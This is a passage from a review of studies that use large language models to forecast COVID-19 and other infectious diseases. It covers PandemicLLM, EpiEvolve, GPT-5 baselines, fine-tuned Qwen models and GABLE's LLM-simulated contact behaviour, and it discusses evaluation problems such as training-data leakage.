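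PandemicLLM addresses the first three complaints, which concern inputs, by turning nearly all its input data into text. It addresses the last, which concerns the output, by predicting one of five trend classes, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase", one and three weeks ahead, rather than the number of admissions. Du and colleagues argue that reporting errors make exact counts a poor target. They also note that a hub forecast's 50% and 95% intervals often seem to point to different trends, which confuses readers. A trend class with a probability is easier to understand, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many beds it will need. Evaluators also cannot score it with WIS, so the results are hard to compare with those of the hubs.

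The model uses four kinds of data:

| Data | Content | Form in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State characteristics | Population, age, race, health-system scores, 2020 presidential vote | Phrases for the state's rank, such as "close to the national average" |
| Epidemic data | Hospital admissions, cases, vaccinations | Short descriptions, plus a learned code for admissions |
| Public health policy | Rules for schools, workplaces, events, gatherings and the protection of elderly people | The current level of each rule and any change since the week before |
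| Variants | Official reports on how a variant spreads, its severity and its resistance to immunity; CDC estimates of its share of infections | A short summary and a sentence about the recent trend |

The dataset contains 5,200 records, one for each state and week from January 2021 to January 2023, each with a prompt of about 300 words. People wrote the templates for state characteristics and policies, and summarised the variant reports. ChatGPT described the trends in series such as vaccination rates in one sentence each.

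The hospital series needed different treatment because LLMs handle long strings of numbers poorly. Du and colleagues passed it through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network similar to an LSTM. If $X$ is the series of admission rates, the GRU computes

$$z = g(X)$$

where $z$ is a list of numbers of the same length as the lists that the LLM uses internally to represent words. The program puts $z$ in place of a marker in the prompt, so the LLM processes the whole series as if it were one more word.

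The LLM is LLaMA 2, which Meta released publicly in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Du and colleagues added five new words to its vocabulary, one for each class. The forecast is the set of probabilities the model assigns to these words at the end of the prompt. The team kept the main layers of LLaMA 2 fixed and trained only the GRU, the word representations at the input and the output layer. The model's ability to draw inferences from a sentence about immunity therefore comes largely from Meta's training, while training on the pandemic data connected such sentences with hospital trends.

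### One week in New York

The preprint's *Supplementary Information* contains an example prompt for New York from when BA.5 was spreading. By then, 91% of the state's population had received at least one vaccine dose and 46% a booster, and about 2.5% had a reported infection in the past three months. The school policy had just changed from recommended closure to no restrictions. BA.5 had grown from 21% to 31% of infections in recent weeks. The summary of the official report describes BA.5 as having a strong growth advantage and increased escape from immunity, but no significant increase in severity.

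The example does not include the hospital figures, so suppose weekly admissions over the last three weeks were 8, 10 and 12 per 100,000 people. The GRU encodes this series, and the LLM combines it with the text. The model might then assign a 50% probability to a substantial increase, 35% to a moderate increase and 15% to the other classes together. The forecast is the most probable class, in this case a substantial increase.

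The correct class depends on the difference between next week's admission rate, $h_{t+1}$, and a smoothed three-week average, $\bar h_t$:

$$D = h_{t+1} - \bar h_t$$

A value of $D$ above 3 is a substantial increase, and a value between 1 and 3 is a moderate one. Between −1 and 1 the trend is stable. The two classes of decrease use the same thresholds with negative signs. For three-week forecasts, the thresholds are 1.5 and 4.5 instead of 1 and 3. In New York the average is 10, so if admissions reach 14 next week, $D$ is 4, which is a substantial increase, and the forecast is correct.

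Du and colleagues chose a smoothed reference to reduce the influence of reporting errors, but near a peak, the correct class can be an increase even when admissions fall. If the average covers the latest three weeks, as assumed here, and admissions stay at 12, $D$ is 2 and the correct class is a moderate increase. If admissions fall to 11.5, $D$ is 1.5 and the class is the same. A model can therefore predict the class correctly but miss the turning point, or predict the fall but get the class wrong by labelling it a decrease.

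The thresholds are also absolute. A 20% rise from a steady rate of 4 per 100,000 adds 0.8 and counts as stable, while the same rise from 40 adds 8 and counts as substantial. The early weeks of a wave, when a warning would be most useful, can easily be classed as stable.

### The 16-week test

For the preprint, Du and colleagues trained and validated the model on data up to September 2022 and tested it on the following 16 weeks. Over those weeks, national admissions fell, levelled off and then rose. The table shows the three versions of PandemicLLM and the two reference models that were most accurate at one horizon or the other. It also gives the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities assigned to the five classes and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives every class 20% scores 0.8.

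| Model | Accuracy, one week | Brier score, one week | Accuracy, three weeks | Brier score, three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 0.668 | 45.4% | 0.739 |
| PandemicLLM, 13 billion | 56.0% | 0.634 | 46.4% | 0.695 |
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion | 57.1% | 0.667 | 48.6% | 0.687 |
| GRU without an LLM | 46.8% | 0.667 | 37.8% | 0.745 |
| Previous trend | 47.1% | 0.660 | 34.3% | 0.761 |

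PandemicLLM predicted the right class more often than any reference model, by about 8 to 11 percentage points, and its errors were usually off by only one class. Its probabilities were less impressive, since the simple previous-trend baseline had a better Brier score at one week than two of the three LLMs.

Overconfidence is a likely reason. When the 13-billion-parameter version gave its chosen class a probability of at least 85%, it was right 73% of the time at one week and 64% at three weeks. The stated probabilities are too high, but accuracy does rise with confidence, which is why Du and colleagues present confidence as a dependable guide. It can help an official decide which forecasts to trust more. The individual models in the US hub had a similar problem, as their intervals were too narrow.

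The reference models were also fairly weak. The previous-trend baseline gives every state the same probabilities, equal to the share of states in each class the week before, so it ignores each state's own recent trend. The neural networks were trained to predict the admission rate, which Du and colleagues then converted into classes, whereas PandemicLLM was trained to predict the classes directly. The networks also had numerical data on policy and vaccination but none on variants. Some of PandemicLLM's advantage may therefore come from training on the right target or having more data, rather than from an LLM's ability to interpret text. The comparison included no forecasts from the hub.

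Removing the GRU from the 7-billion-parameter version lowered its one-week accuracy from 55.4% to 44.6%, below the previous-trend baseline. Replacing the GRU with a simpler recurrent network lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, and replacing it with an LSTM lowered it by about three. The text evidently did not make up for losing the GRU's numerical summary of recent admissions. A GRU without the LLM also did no better than the baseline, so the combination was more useful than either part, although the stand-alone GRU was trained on a different target.

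Du and colleagues report that PandemicLLM's advantage was largest while admissions were falling and as they approached a peak. It was particularly good at predicting substantial decreases, but its predictions of growth were less reliable. When the 13-billion-parameter version predicted a substantial increase, admissions rose at least moderately in 74% of cases at one week and 62% at three weeks.

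These results are encouraging, but the 16 weeks included only one national decline and one rise, and most states followed the national trend. PandemicLLM did worse in several states that did not, such as Wyoming and Maine, which suggests that it may have learned the national trend better than local changes.

### Adding a variant report without retraining

The rise in admissions at the end of the test coincided with the spread of the BQ.1 variant, which began to grow in October 2022 and was dominant in the United States by December. The World Health Organization published its first assessment of BQ.1 on 27 October. That week, Du and colleagues added a summary of the assessment and the latest estimates of BQ.1's share to the prompts, without retraining the model. They then compared the model's three-week forecasts with those of versions that had no variant information.

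The 13-billion-parameter version's error fell by an average of 28.2%, and its confidence rose by 20.1%. Error here is the squared distance between each possible class and the actual class, weighted by the probability the model gave to that possible class. The 7-billion-parameter version improved less. The improvement was clearest while BQ.1 was replacing BA.5.

This is the best evidence in the preprint that an LLM can use news about a variant it was not trained on. But the training data included similar summaries for BA.2, BA.4 and BA.5. The BA.5 summary described "high growth advantages over other sublineages", and the BQ.1 summary described a "significant growth advantage over other sublineages". The model could have learned that such phrases tend to come before a rise. That is useful, but the result does not show how the model would handle a variant whose description is unlike anything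 in its training data.

It is also unclear whether the official text helped. The versions without variant information lacked both the written description and BQ.1's rising share, a number that conventional models can use. Du and members of the same team had already included variant frequencies in an earlier deep-learning model of cases and deaths. Testing a version with the share but not the description would show how much the text contributed.

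The preprint does not include a similar test of policy text. Autumn 2022 would have been a poor time for one, because few states still had restrictions that could change. Whether a model could predict the effect of a school closure from the wording of the order, one of the main attractions of LLMs for forecasting, remained largely untested.

### Eighty-one weeks and five variant periods

In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach over a much longer period. They rebuilt PandemicLLM on a newer LLM, Qwen3-14B-Base, and fine-tuned it on data up to the end of May 2021. They made a one-week forecast for each state every week from 7 June 2021 to 19 December 2022, 4,050 forecasts in all. Each week, the program finalized all 50 forecasts before it received any of the outcomes.

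This was a harder test than the preprint's. The original model had trained on data that included Delta, the first Omicron waves and the start of BA.5, whereas the rebuilt one had to forecast all of them without having seen anything similar. Lu and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including their own system, EpiEvolve:

| Accuracy | Late Alpha and Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | Whole period |
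|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, rebuilt | 58.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 56.1% |
| The same, retrained at intervals | 58.7% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 56.6% |
| Claude, given examples in its prompt | 56.3% | 62.4% | 56.1% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 55.7% |
| EpiEvolve | 62.4% | 75.1% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 39.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 13.9% | 16.5% | 32.5% |

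The rebuilt PandemicLLM lost 21 percentage points between BA.2 and BA.5, even though its prompts included text about the new variant. Evidently, including relevant information in a model's prompt does not ensure that the model can use it well. Retraining at intervals recovered only three of the lost points.

Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing distance between the new conditions and the training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rose under BA.1, which caused the most abrupt wave of the period. The class thresholds may be part of the reason. In a very large wave, admissions rise and then fall by far more than 3 per 100,000 a week, so most weeks clearly belong in one of the two extreme classes. In a slower wave, more weeks fall close to a threshold, where a small error can put a forecast in the wrong class. Accuracy under different variants therefore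 depends on the shape of each wave as well as the skill of the model.

### A memory of past errors

EpiEvolve stores notes on its earlier forecasts and adds the most relevant notes to each new prompt. The LLM's parameters stay fixed after the initial training.

Once the outcome is known, an LLM compares it with the forecast and writes a one-sentence lesson about which information should have changed the prediction. The program stores the lesson with the state, date, forecast, outcome and variant period. For the next forecast, it retrieves eight earlier cases that resemble the current one. It gives cases from the same variant period full weight and others half, so forecasts early in a new period use cases from older periods, and cases from the new period gradually replace them.

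Every four weeks, an LLM also turns recurring lessons into if–then rules. Each rule has a confidence $c$, which is the share of past matches in which it was right, and a count $n$ of those matches. After a new match, the program updates the confidence to

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{nc + r}{n+1}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the rule was right and 0 if it was wrong. The program also writes new rules whenever a different variant becomes dominant or forecast errors rise well above their initial level. Over the 81 weeks, changes of variant triggered this four times and errors three times.

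Lu and colleagues illustrate the process with Florida in the week of 13 June 2022, when BA.5 was beginning to spread. Four of the state's last five weeks had been stable and one had seen a moderate decrease. Without any notes, the LLM predicted another stable week. EpiEvolve retrieved three kinds of evidence, including a case from neighbouring Georgia, where admissions had risen the week before, and one from Florida, where they had risen when BA.1 arrived. It also found a rule that predicted a moderate increase if the variant text contained the word "emerging", at least two of the last five weeks had been stable and fewer than 75% of people were vaccinated. The rule had been right in 71% of 14 matches. EpiEvolve predicted a moderate increase with a probability of 62%, which was correct. EpiEvolve then raised the rule's confidence to $(14 \times 0.71 + 1)/15$, or about 73%.

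Models of past counts tend to get this kind of forecast wrong. However, Lu and colleagues picked this one example, and they did not separately score the weeks in which a state's trend changed. Over the whole period, EpiEvolve correctly identified 75% of stable weeks, 65% of substantial increases and 55% of moderate increases. Because trends often last for several weeks, a model could achieve much of this accuracy by detecting rises that had already begun.

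On average, each part of the memory improved accuracy. Retrieving similar cases raised it from 56.1% to 59.1%, adding the written lessons raised it to 60.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 62.9%. Limiting the memory to cases from the same state reduced accuracy to 59.8%, presumably because a variant often reaches other states first. EpiEvolve's lead over the rebuilt PandemicLLM grew from about four points before BA.5 to about 13 afterwards. By then EpiEvolve had recorded several changes of variant, while the rebuilt PandemicLLM still relied on what it had learned by May 2021.

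The 62.9% figure may be slightly optimistic. Lu and colleagues varied the number of retrieved cases, the interval between new rules and the threshold for detecting a change, and every alternative they report did worse on the same 81 weeks. If they chose the settings based on those results, some of the advantage would not carry over to a new epidemic. But even the worst setting reached 61.2%, so the choice of settings cannot explain most of the improvement.

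Lu and colleagues also report that EpiEvolve took an average of two weeks to recover after a change of variant, compared with five for the rebuilt PandemicLLM. Their measure counts the weeks until accuracy first reaches the method's own later average under the new variant. A model whose accuracy fell from 64% to 43% and stayed there would count as having recovered after one week. The averages come from only four changes of variant, and a single week of high accuracy by chance can count as recovery.

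Averaged over the four changes of variant, the rebuilt PandemicLLM's accuracy fell to about 45% and barely improved over the next six weeks. EpiEvolve's accuracy fell to about 58% and had settled at its new level by the second week. Its main advantage was a smaller initial loss of accuracy. It still lost 12 points between BA.2 and BA.5, so its memory reduced the new variant's effect but didn't eliminate it.

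### The comparison with the hub's ensemble

The hub's median ensemble, which Lu and colleagues call the CDC ensemble, scored only 32.5% overall and 13.9% under BA.5. Picking one of the five classes at random would score 20% on average, and always predicting "stable" would have scored 29% over the whole period. The ensemble is the best-established American forecast, so a worse-than-chance score over months suggests a problem with the comparison.

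The ensemble predicted numbers of admissions, so Lu and colleagues had to convert its forecasts into trend classes. For each state and week, they assigned each of the 23 quantiles to a class and chose the class with the most quantiles. This procedure favours the extreme classes when a forecast is uncertain, because those classes have no outer limit, while the three in the middle are each 2 per 100,000 wide.

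Suppose that a state's recent average is 12 admissions per 100,000 and the ensemble's median forecast is also 12. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a 95% interval from about 4 to 20, the quantiles fall into these classes:

| Class | Probability | Number of quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial decrease | 23% | 6 |
| Moderate decrease | 17% | 4 |
| Stable | 20% | 3 |
| Moderate increase | 17% | 4 |
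| Substantial increase | 23% | 6 |

The median forecast is no change, so classifying it alone would have given "stable". Yet "stable" gets the fewest quantiles, and the two extreme classes tie for the most. If the forecast were even slightly higher, the conversion could classify it as a substantial increase. The hub's quantile levels are also more closely spaced in the tails, so the extreme classes get a few more quantiles than their probabilities justify.

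This does not prove that the conversion caused the score of 13.9%, because the ensemble's record on cases shows that it did have trouble when variants changed. But the conversion penalises forecasts for wide intervals, which are often appropriate when variants change. The LLMs avoided this penalty because they were trained directly on the classes. A fairer test would have the LLMs predict admissions and score all the forecasts with WIS.

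Lu and colleagues also did not report how often simply repeating each state's latest class would give the right forecast. This could be a strong baseline because the smoothed average changes slowly. The 62.9% result therefore shows that EpiEvolve improved on the rebuilt PandemicLLM, but not how either model compares with this baseline.

### What the LLMs may already have known

EpiEvolve's weekly procedure keeps later outcomes out of its notes, but it cannot remove what the LLM learned before the test. Qwen3 was released in 2025, and its training text very probably included accounts of the Delta and Omicron waves. The prompts gave the state, date and variant name, which made it easy for the model to use that information. The LLM that wrote the lessons may also have been trained on text describing how each wave ended.

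The original 16-week test is less exposed to this problem. Meta says LLaMA 2's main training data ends in September 2022, about when the test began. That data is therefore unlikely to include the outcome of the BQ.1 wave, which makes the test with the variant report more convincing. If the published version's 19 months come from the period covered by the preprint's data, which ended in January 2023, some of them must fall before September 2022.

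An LLM is unlikely to remember the exact trend in Wyoming in a particular week, and the rebuilt PandemicLLM's poor results under BA.5 suggest that it did not. But a vague memory can be enough to improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the effect by assuming that memory moves a forecast some fraction $w$ of the way from an honest estimate towards the true outcome. If the honest forecast's squared error is $b$, memory reduces it by

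$$b\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose a forecaster who does not know the outcome gives a 30% chance to a rise in admissions that then happens. The squared error is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If an LLM's memory of the outcome moves that forecast halfway to the truth, the probability rises to 65% and the error falls to about 0.12. This reduction is 75% of what knowing the answer would give. Leakage helps most with outcomes that were surprising at the time and that the training text covered well, such as a new wave that forecasters missed and newspapers then wrote about for months. It could therefore make an LLM look best at the turning points where other models failed.

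We cannot tell from scores alone how much of this happened. A common check is whether a model does better on events before the end of its training data than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading LLMs, using only questions whose answers came after the models' training data ended. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model knows more about the months just after its training than about a more distant future. To separate this advantage from that of having read about the outcomes, an evaluator needs outside information, such as a comparable model that cannot have read about them.

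Telling an LLM to ignore everything after a certain date is unreliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that LLMs cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from before the cutoff. Training a model only on older text avoids this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small LLMs, each trained from scratch on text up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. A model whose text ended in 2021 could not have read about BA.5, so a good result would be hard to attribute to memory. A poor result could reflect the model's size, because these models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones in PandemicLLM.

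Comparing EpiEvolve with the rebuilt PandemicLLM avoids part of the problem, because both use the same LLM and so start with the same knowledge. The improvement from 56.1% to 62.9% is therefore more credible than either figure alone. Some of the improvement could still come from remembered information, since a retrieved case or a rule about an emerging variant could prompt the LLM to use information from its training data.

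The other inputs may also include information that forecasters did not have at the time. Du and colleagues respected the release dates of the variant reports, but they list their hospital data as accessed on 1 January 2024, about a year after the test period. By then, health departments could have corrected the original figures. Estimates of a variant's share tend to improve as laboratories sequence more samples, so a rise from 21% to 31% may have been less clear at the time than it is in the prompt. Lu and colleagues state that each prompt contained only information available before the forecast, but they do not describe using archived versions of the hospital data. The hub's ensemble was the only forecaster in their comparison that certainly used the figures available at the time.

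## Language models as direct forecasters and as inputs to other models

Researchers had to train PandemicLLM on pandemic data before it could forecast. A forecaster can instead give a general-purpose LLM the latest counts and ask for the next one. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 on counts of COVID-19 patients in 60 Pennsylvania counties. GPT-5 did about as well as persistence, and its forecasts usually changed direction a week after the epidemic did.

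### GPT-5 and eight weekly values

Each prompt contained the county's name, eight dated weekly values and an instruction to return one number for the following week. The values were 14-day averages of the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital. Makkuni and Joshi ran every forecast three times because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. They compared GPT-5 with simple models that used the same eight weeks of data, including exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight and here also extended the recent trend.

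They measured each error as a percentage of the actual value and sorted the counties into three groups by their average number of patients:

| Average error one week ahead | Fewest patients | Middle group | Most patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| Autoregression | 32.4% | 26.9% | 20.1% |
| Autoregression with indicators (ARX) | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% |
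| GPT-5, prompted directly | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| HybridARX | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

Persistence did better than GPT-5 in the groups of counties with the fewest and the most patients, and about as well in the middle group. GPT-5 did better than the autoregression in all three groups, but the autoregression was a weak baseline because it was fitted to only eight data points.

GPT-5's forecasts were 0.6% too high on average, compared with 0.7% too high for persistence and 3.4% too low for exponential smoothing. An average error near zero doesn't show that a model's forecasts are accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Persistence, for example, averages near zero even though it is too low on every rise and too high on every fall.

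Makkuni and Joshi measured timing by finding the time shift that best aligned the weekly changes in each model's forecasts with the actual changes. GPT-5's forecasts lagged by one week in all 60 counties, as did those from exponential smoothing. Makkuni and Joshi conclude that no model could consistently anticipate changes in demand.

The 14-day averages probably contributed to this. If a hospital averages 100, 120, 140, 120 and 100 patients in five successive weeks, the 14-day averages are 110, 130, 130 and 110. The reported figure therefore stays flat in the week when patient numbers first fall. Successive averages also share half their days, which makes persistence hard to beat one week ahead.

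The prompts contained no text about policies or variants, so the test did not cover the ability to use such text, which is the main attraction of LLMs for forecasters. It shows only that GPT-5 can extend a short series about as well as standard methods. The county names and dates could have helped GPT-5 recall later events from its training text, and Makkuni and Joshi did not test for this. But its forecasts trailed the data in every county, which suggests that it made little use of any such memory.

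### Predicting the indicators instead

In HybridARX, GPT-5 does not predict the number of patients. It predicts next week's values of three indicators: adult intensive-care beds ($B$), COVID-19 patients on ventilators ($V$) and Google searches for loss of smell or taste ($s$). A regression then makes the forecast:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t + c_1 \hat B_{t+1} + c_2 \hat V_{t+1} + c_3 \hat s_{t+1}$$

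Here $y$ is the number of patients, and a hat marks a predicted value. The five coefficients come from the county's previous eight weeks of data. The ordinary ARX model has the same form but uses no LLM.

HybridARX had a lower average error than ARX in all three groups. Makkuni and Joshi suggest that GPT-5 smooths out noise in the indicators before they reach the regression. This is possible, but ARX was also an unusually weak baseline. Eight weeks contain only seven pairs of successive values, too few to estimate five coefficients reliably, so a few odd values can produce absurd forecasts. In Westmoreland County, ARX's average error was 84%, against 18% for HybridARX. Without that county, ARX's error in the group with the most patients would fall from 26% to 23%, while HybridARX's would stay at about 19%.

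A better test of the indicators is to compare HybridARX with the plain autoregression, which doesn't use them. HybridARX improved on it by only one to two percentage points. Persistence, which needs neither indicators nor an LLM, beat HybridARX in all three groups. McDonald and colleagues likewise found that signals of this kind added only modest information beyond past cases.

HybridARX did keep pace with the actual changes in Berks County instead of trailing them by a week. But with 60 counties and several models, a few such exceptions could easily arise by chance.

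### A fine-tuned model on 79 diseases

Training an LLM on surveillance data might improve its forecasts. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B, a small LLM with 3 billion parameters, on monthly data for 79 diseases in China and the United States. They treated cases and deaths as separate tasks, 111 in all, and trained a separate version of the model for each task. They used the first 60% of each series for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing.

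Qwen had a better average rank than all six comparison models, but its lead was statistically significant only over XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. For respiratory infections, the group most relevant to pandemic forecasting, Qwen did not differ significantly from any of the six models. For blood-borne infections, it ranked significantly below XGBoost and exponential smoothing, and its typical error was about twice that of the best alternative.

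Two of the comparison models, TGARCH and EGARCH, are very weak baselines. They come from the study of volatile series and describe how the size of random fluctuations changes over time. In the form Wu and colleagues used, each model's central forecast is the same number for every month. But Qwen's overall lead over them was not significant, and both ranked slightly ahead of it for respiratory infections.

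The study also provides little evidence about short-term forecasting. Each model had to predict the whole test period, 40 months for China and 20 for the United States, without receiving new data along the way. It is also unclear whether Qwen's prompts contained past counts. Wu and colleagues state that they did, but their example is "the number of plague cases in January 2009", and their analysis of the prompt divides it into date, disease and outcome. If the prompts contained no counts, the model could learn seasonal patterns and long-term trends but could not respond to a new outbreak.

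Wu and colleagues checked whether Qwen had memorised the figures by asking the original model, without fine-tuning, for the counts in the test months. Its median error was over a million, so it probably could not reproduce the data from memory, though it might still have learned in training that some diseases rebounded when pandemic restrictions ended.

### Influenza forecasts one to four weeks ahead

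The horizons in Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, are much closer to those of a forecast hub. They predicted the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness in ten US regions, using about 20 years of weekly data. Methods based on language models trailed the best numerical ones:

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead | Average, weeks 1–4 |
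|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore (combination) | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
| PatchTST (numerical) | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| LSTM (numerical) | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| Chronos, best version (LLM-based) | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| TimeLLM (LLM-based) | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA (statistical) | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

ARIMA is a standard family of autoregressive models, and PatchTST is a neural network that processes a time series in short segments. MultiFoundationCore is the team's own model, which combines the output of several other forecasters.

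"LLM-based" is a broad term here. TimeLLM converts stretches of numbers into the internal representations that an LLM uses for words, then converts the result back into numbers. The LLM in this test was GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Chronos uses the design of a language model, but its developers trained it on numerical series. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a current chatbot would do with the same data.

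In a separate one-week test, fine-tuning reduced TimeLLM's error from 10.4 to 0.34. PatchTST was trained on the influenza data in that test and Chronos was not, so some of the gap between them may reflect training more than model design.

Chronos also performed worse at longer horizons, partly because of how it makes a four-week forecast. It predicts one week, treats that prediction as observed data, and repeats the process, so early errors carry forward. PatchTST predicts all four weeks at once. Jafari and colleagues tested an LSTM both ways. The step-by-step version was better at one week (0.121 against 0.145) but worse at four (0.829 against 0.735).

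### Numbers as tokens

Jafari and colleagues suspect a more basic problem with these methods. A language model processes numbers as tokens, pieces of text that it takes one at a time. A numerical model receives counts of 999 and 1,001 as nearly identical inputs, but a language model can receive them as quite different sequences of tokens, and it has to learn from examples that they are close.

Training adds to the difficulty. A language model normally learns by trying to give a high probability $p$ to the correct next token, with a penalty of

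$$-\ln p$$

Suppose each token stands for a level of illness and the correct level is 50. Two models each give level 50 a probability of 10%, but one gives 60% to level 51 and the other gives 60% to level 90. Both get the same penalty, about 2.3, although the first was nearly right. Squared error would penalize the second model much more.

Chronos rescales each series and rounds every value to one of a fixed set of levels, each with its own token, so it doesn't split numbers into digits. But the rounding discards some detail, and the training penalty still doesn't depend on how far the predicted level is from the correct one. Jafari and colleagues argue that such conversions can blur the slope and acceleration of an epidemic curve, which short-term forecasts depend on most.

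The argument is plausible, but their benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of tokens because it never compares the same model with and without them. GPT-5 received its numbers as ordinary text and still roughly matched the persistence baseline. Developers can also work around the problem. Du and colleagues used a separate network to encode hospital admissions for PandemicLLM, and Wu and colleagues gave Qwen an output layer that returns a number directly.

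Differences in the data may explain more. With eight values per county, a numerical model has almost nothing to learn from, so an LLM that needs no fitting can compete. With about 1,000 weeks per region, a numerical model can learn how influenza seasons usually develop. The horizon also matters. Continuing the latest values is often enough one week ahead, and Chronos's error was only 17% higher than PatchTST's at that horizon, but it was 73% higher at four weeks. Over Wu and colleagues' 20 to 40 months, the latest trend hardly matters, and accuracy depends mostly on getting the season and the general level right. These explanations are tentative because the three studies differ in all these respects at once, and none scored turning points separately.

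### GABLE: simulating who meets whom

An LLM may be more useful for predicting how people will change their contacts, which is information that mechanistic models need but lack. Uncertainty about these changes was a large part of the difficulty of forecasting in Spain in spring 2020. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GABLE, a system that uses an LLM to simulate the changes and passes the results to a model of COVID-19 in France. The model divides the population into children, adolescents, adults and seniors. The team includes Hongru Du, who led the work on PandemicLLM.

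GABLE starts from diaries in which 650 people in France recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. Each week, the program gives the LLM one diary at a time, with the current rules and the state of the epidemic, and prompts it to predict which meetings would still take place.

One of the diaries belongs to a 45-year-old with eight contacts: two at work, two at home, two in shops or other public places, one on public transport and one during a leisure activity. The prompt for the week of 2 November 2020 lists the rules of the second national lockdown, including the closure of non-essential workplaces, and states that they have just come into force. It also reports that weekly cases have fallen from 332,505 to 303,116 while deaths have risen from 3,154 to 4,794. The instructions ask the LLM to weigh the law and the risk of infection against lost income, caring duties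 and fatigue after 33 weeks of restrictions.

Suppose the LLM keeps one colleague and the two people at home. This person's contacts then fall from eight to three. The program applies two fixed rules, removing school contacts during holidays and preserving a minimum of contact within households, and averages the diaries into a contact matrix. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is the number of people in age group $j$ whom someone in group $i$ meets per day. Leaving aside variants, vaccination and differences between patients, the daily risk of infection for a person in group $i$ is

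$$\lambda_i = \beta\,\alpha \sum_j M_{ij}\,\frac{I_j}{N_j}$$

where $I_j/N_j$ is the infectious share of group $j$ and $\beta$ is the rate of transmission per contact. The correcting factor $\alpha$ scales all contacts up or down to match past hospital admissions. If every adult's contacts fell from eight to three, as in this diary, and the other terms stayed the same, adults' risk would fall by 62.5%.

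The epidemic model then simulates new hospital admissions over seven days. In a forecast, these admissions replace reported cases and deaths in the next week's prompt. The LLM processes every diary again, and the cycle repeats for four weeks. If admissions rise, the LLM can reduce contacts, which slows the simulated epidemic.

### Forecasts of the autumn 2020 wave

Mao and colleagues made 13 weekly forecasts from 14 September to 7 December 2020, a period that included the rise of the wave, the second lockdown and the decline. They compared GABLE with three statistical models and with a version of the same epidemic model that estimated contacts from mobility data.

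GABLE's average WIS was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the mobility version and 3,047 to 4,148 for the statistical models. One week ahead, it only tied with ARIMA (782 and 781). Two to four weeks ahead, it beat every reference model, and its WIS was 46–54% lower than the mobility version's. Its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, compared with 71–83% for the others.

These are large gains at the horizons where forecasts usually deteriorate, but the comparison models had some disadvantages. The mobility version kept contacts fixed at their latest level because future mobility was unknown, while GABLE could adjust them each week. GABLE also had the school holiday dates, which any model could use. Mao and colleagues did not test a simple formula that lowers contacts as admissions rise, like the behavioural rule that Hong and colleagues built into their SEIR model. It is therefore unclear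 how much of the improvement required an LLM. The statistical models had fewer than 20 weeks of data at the first forecast, and all the results come from one wave in one country.

### The second lockdown

GABLE did worst in the forecasts it made on 12 and 26 October, which extended past the start of the lockdown. Mao and colleagues had kept the policies in each prompt as they stood on the forecast date, so the LLM kept simulating behaviour under the old rules. Its projected contacts were 51% and 38% higher than in GABLE's later reconstruction of the same weeks, which led GABLE to predict far too many admissions. When policies barely changed, projected contacts stayed within 3% of the reconstruction for two weeks.

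They then repeated all 13 forecasts with the policies that France actually adopted, still withholding later admissions. The new forecasts showed admissions falling with the lockdown. The two forecasts made on 26 October for the week of 23 November differed by more than the actual number of admissions that week. The average error across all the forecasts rose from 2.8% at one week to 21.7% at four weeks, and GABLE tended to exaggerate the decline.

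This second test is a scenario projection whose assumptions came true, so it cannot be compared directly with an ordinary forecast. It does address whether an LLM can estimate the effect of a policy from a description of it, a question that the work on PandemicLLM left open. The results are encouraging, although a simple formula linking contacts to the strictness of the rules might also have predicted a downturn.

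An LLM could have an advantage over such a formula when two policies are equally strict overall but affect different activities. For late November, Mao and colleagues compared closing all schools with delaying the end of the lockdown by a week, which had the same average score on a standard index of strictness. GABLE predicted that the school closure would cut contacts by 15.9% and the delay by 2.9%. The difference is plausible, but neither policy was adopted, so nobody can check the figures.

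### Differences between LLMs

The forecasts all used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to limit the number of queries. Thirteen four-week forecasts with 650 diaries already require about 34,000 answers. Mao and colleagues compared three LLMs only in a reconstruction of the epidemic from March 2020 to July 2021:

| Source of contacts | Correlation with mobility-based contacts | Median correcting factor |
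|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Mobility data | | 1.20 |
| Pre-pandemic diaries, unchanged | | 0.48 |

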